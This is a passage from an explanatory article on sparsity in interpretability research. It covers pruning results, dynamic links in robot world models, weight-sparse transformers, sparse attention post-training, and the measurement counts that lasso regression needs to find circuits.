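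Turner and colleagues then removed the weights with the least effect on the model's predictions. Removing 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, and there was no natural cutoff, because the effects varied smoothly over ten orders of magnitude. They estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit to the model's predictions, and 13.6% provide 99%. Whether the links are "few" depends on how much of the model's behaviour a researcher wants to explain.

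A large weight isn't always important. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the model outweigh it, so it rarely affects the prediction. The weight is still a direct link by the definition used here, and a regression on the score of "utions" could find it.

Turner and colleagues suspect that other components would give a sparser description of the same model, but changing the components can also change the links. Researchers often replace MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose sparse features can each write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with known wiring, that such a network can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step links. This sum predicts the same behaviour but leaves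 out the intermediate steps.

### Links that exist only some of the time

Researchers who build world models often assume that each part of the environment depends on only a few others. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on eight simulated robot-control tasks. Their simulator can calculate the slope of each variable's next value with respect to each current value. If a slope is zero at every moment, there is no link between those two variables.

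In four of the eight tasks, every slope between state variables was non-zero at some point in the recordings. In the other four, 5% to 19% of these slopes were always zero. These percentages are upper limits on the share of possible links that are missing, because a slope that was zero in all the recordings could be non-zero in a situation that never came up. Every motor command affected every state variable at some point.

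Many links appeared and disappeared with physical contact. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, more slopes were zero while the object turned freely than while the finger pushed it. The pattern of zero slopes usually lasted for several time steps before it changed.

A single lasso fitted to the whole recording underestimates links that exist only during contact. If a link has a strength of 1 but exists only 10% of the time, its average coefficient is about 0.1, and any λ above that removes it. Fitting the moments of contact separately would recover the full strength, if the researcher knows when they occur. Attention creates a similar problem in transformers, because the input determines which tokens a head reads from.

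None of these tasks has more than 18 state variables, and Pandaram and colleagues recorded a million steps of each. With that much data, ordinary least squares doesn't require the links to be few, and an l1 penalty would mostly risk deleting real ones.

### Links in the environment and links in the model

A world model can predict its environment well without having the same links. Pandaram and colleagues trained small networks to predict the next state in each task. The networks had far fewer zero slopes than the simulator, even when training also rewarded them for matching the simulator's slopes. An l1 penalty on the slopes produced more zeros but made the predictions worse. A regression that returned the robot's true links would therefore misdescribe these networks.

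*Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (Petri, Asprino and Gangemi, 2025) compares the two kinds of links in a simple video game based on Pong. Its networks predict the next frame from a list of objects, such as the ball and the two paddles, and use attention to pass information between objects. During training, a penalty on the number of attention paths pushes the networks to close unneeded links. The paper tests this setup with a transformer and with a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the past.

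| Network | Prediction error | Structural Hamming distance from the game's links |
|---|---|---|
| State-space model with penalty | 0.000290 | 1.41 |
| State-space model without penalty | 0.000346 | 16.40 |
| Transformer with penalty | 0.000527 | 11.15 |
| Transformer without penalty | 0.000534 | 16.81 |

Without the penalty, both networks linked every pair of objects. Prediction error rose by only 19% in the state-space model and 1% in the transformer, so it was a poor indicator of this. The penalty didn't guarantee the right links, as the transformer's distance of 11.15 shows.

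In the networks without a penalty, information could flow between every pair of objects, even where the game has no such influence, so the large distances don't mean that someone misread those networks. But an open attention link only permits an influence, so the number of links that matter may be smaller. Petri and colleagues didn't intervene on the links to find out.

A lasso can also recover the environment's links from a world model's activations without showing how the model works. In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) learned a map from a trained video generator's internal representation of each frame to the physical state of the filmed system. They then used a lasso to predict each state variable from the previous state. The lasso recovered every link correctly for a falling body. For a robot, its F1 score, which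 penalises both missed and false links and is 1 when there are none, was about 0.92.

Sandilya and colleagues gave the procedure the number of causes for each variable, so it didn't need a stopping rule. The frames also came from existing videos, so the regression describes how the filmed objects moved. Testing whether the video generator uses the same links when it produces a new video would require interventions on its activations.

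### Models trained to have few links

A lasso can make the description of a model sparse without changing the model, while a penalty or limit during training changes the model itself. In the OpenAI project *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and kept only the largest weights after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

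They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, while holding the parts outside the circuit at their average values. At the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many links as circuits in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. The circuit for closing strings has nine links. Its four main components have 41 links in total to the rest of the network, or about ten each.

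Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Among models of the same total size, those with fewer non-zero weights have smaller circuits but predict code less well. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They also trained sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer. In two early tests, they translated a change to one component of the sparse model into a change to the ordinary model, and it had the expected effect.

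A small circuit that performs a task isn't necessarily the one the full model uses. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the main experiment. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two language tasks, but on a third only some of them did, and the difference was smaller. Drori then applied the same search to a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that was more than 95% accurate, although there is no reason to expect the full model to behave this way. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten components.

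*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a different problem with small circuits. Across 16 prompts, circuits of 20 neurons on average reproduced the model's confidence in the right word almost exactly. Removing those neurons typically cut that confidence to 12% of its original level, but on some prompts much of it remained. Other neurons can evidently support the same answer, so the model has more relevant links than these small circuits contain.

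Sparse attention takes much less compute because researchers can add it to an existing model. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) put a gate on every connection between two tokens in each attention head. They then trained the model further to close as many gates as possible while keeping its loss close to a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29.

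The circuits also became simpler. Depending on the task, explaining 90% of the models' preference for the right answer took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads than before and 5 to 97 times fewer attention connections. This shows that the original models could have done nearly as well with far fewer connections, but not that they used only a few. The gates also limit connections between tokens rather than links between features. In GPT-2, each link between features passed through about 16 times fewer attention connections, which makes a link easier to trace but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of links.

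### What these counts mean for the regression

Wainwright's threshold gives a rough way to compare these cases. The table assumes independent predictors and effects strong enough to detect, so real experiments would need more measurements.

| Outcome | Candidate causes | Causes that matter | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score of Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 heads | 5 | 75 |
| Verb choice of Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 neurons | 200 | 5,400 |
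| One neuron in the verb circuit | 500 earlier neurons | 100 | 1,300 |
| One layer-6 feature in Geneformer | 4,065 features | 151 | 2,650 |
| One component of a weight-sparse model | 2,000 components | 10 | 160 |

The cause counts in the first two rows come from searches for small circuits, which can leave out backups and weak contributors. The 2,000 candidates in the last row are assumed for illustration.

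Sparsity saves the most runs when the outcome is a model's performance on one narrow task. Finding 200 neurons among 458,752 could take about 1% as many runs as ablating each neuron. Each neuron's effect would be small, though, so noise could considerably raise the number of runs needed. For links between neurons in the verb circuit, the threshold is higher than the number of candidates, so assuming few links saves no runs. The assumption would save many runs in a weight-sparse model, but researchers can read that model's direct links from its non-zero weights. Such models would be more useful for testing the lasso, because their wiring is known and they are closer to real language models than the small networks used to test CircuitLasso.

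Having too many links is a more serious problem for planned ablations than for recorded activations, because every extra ablation requires another evaluation of the model, whereas recording activations on more text takes little compute. Yin and colleagues had 8,551 sentences for 32,768 features, so they had to assume that links were few. With several hundred thousand sentences, they could drop that assumption and use ordinary least squares, as long as no feature was an exact linear combination of others. More text would not remove the errors in the feature strengths, and features that rarely occur together would still need far more data.
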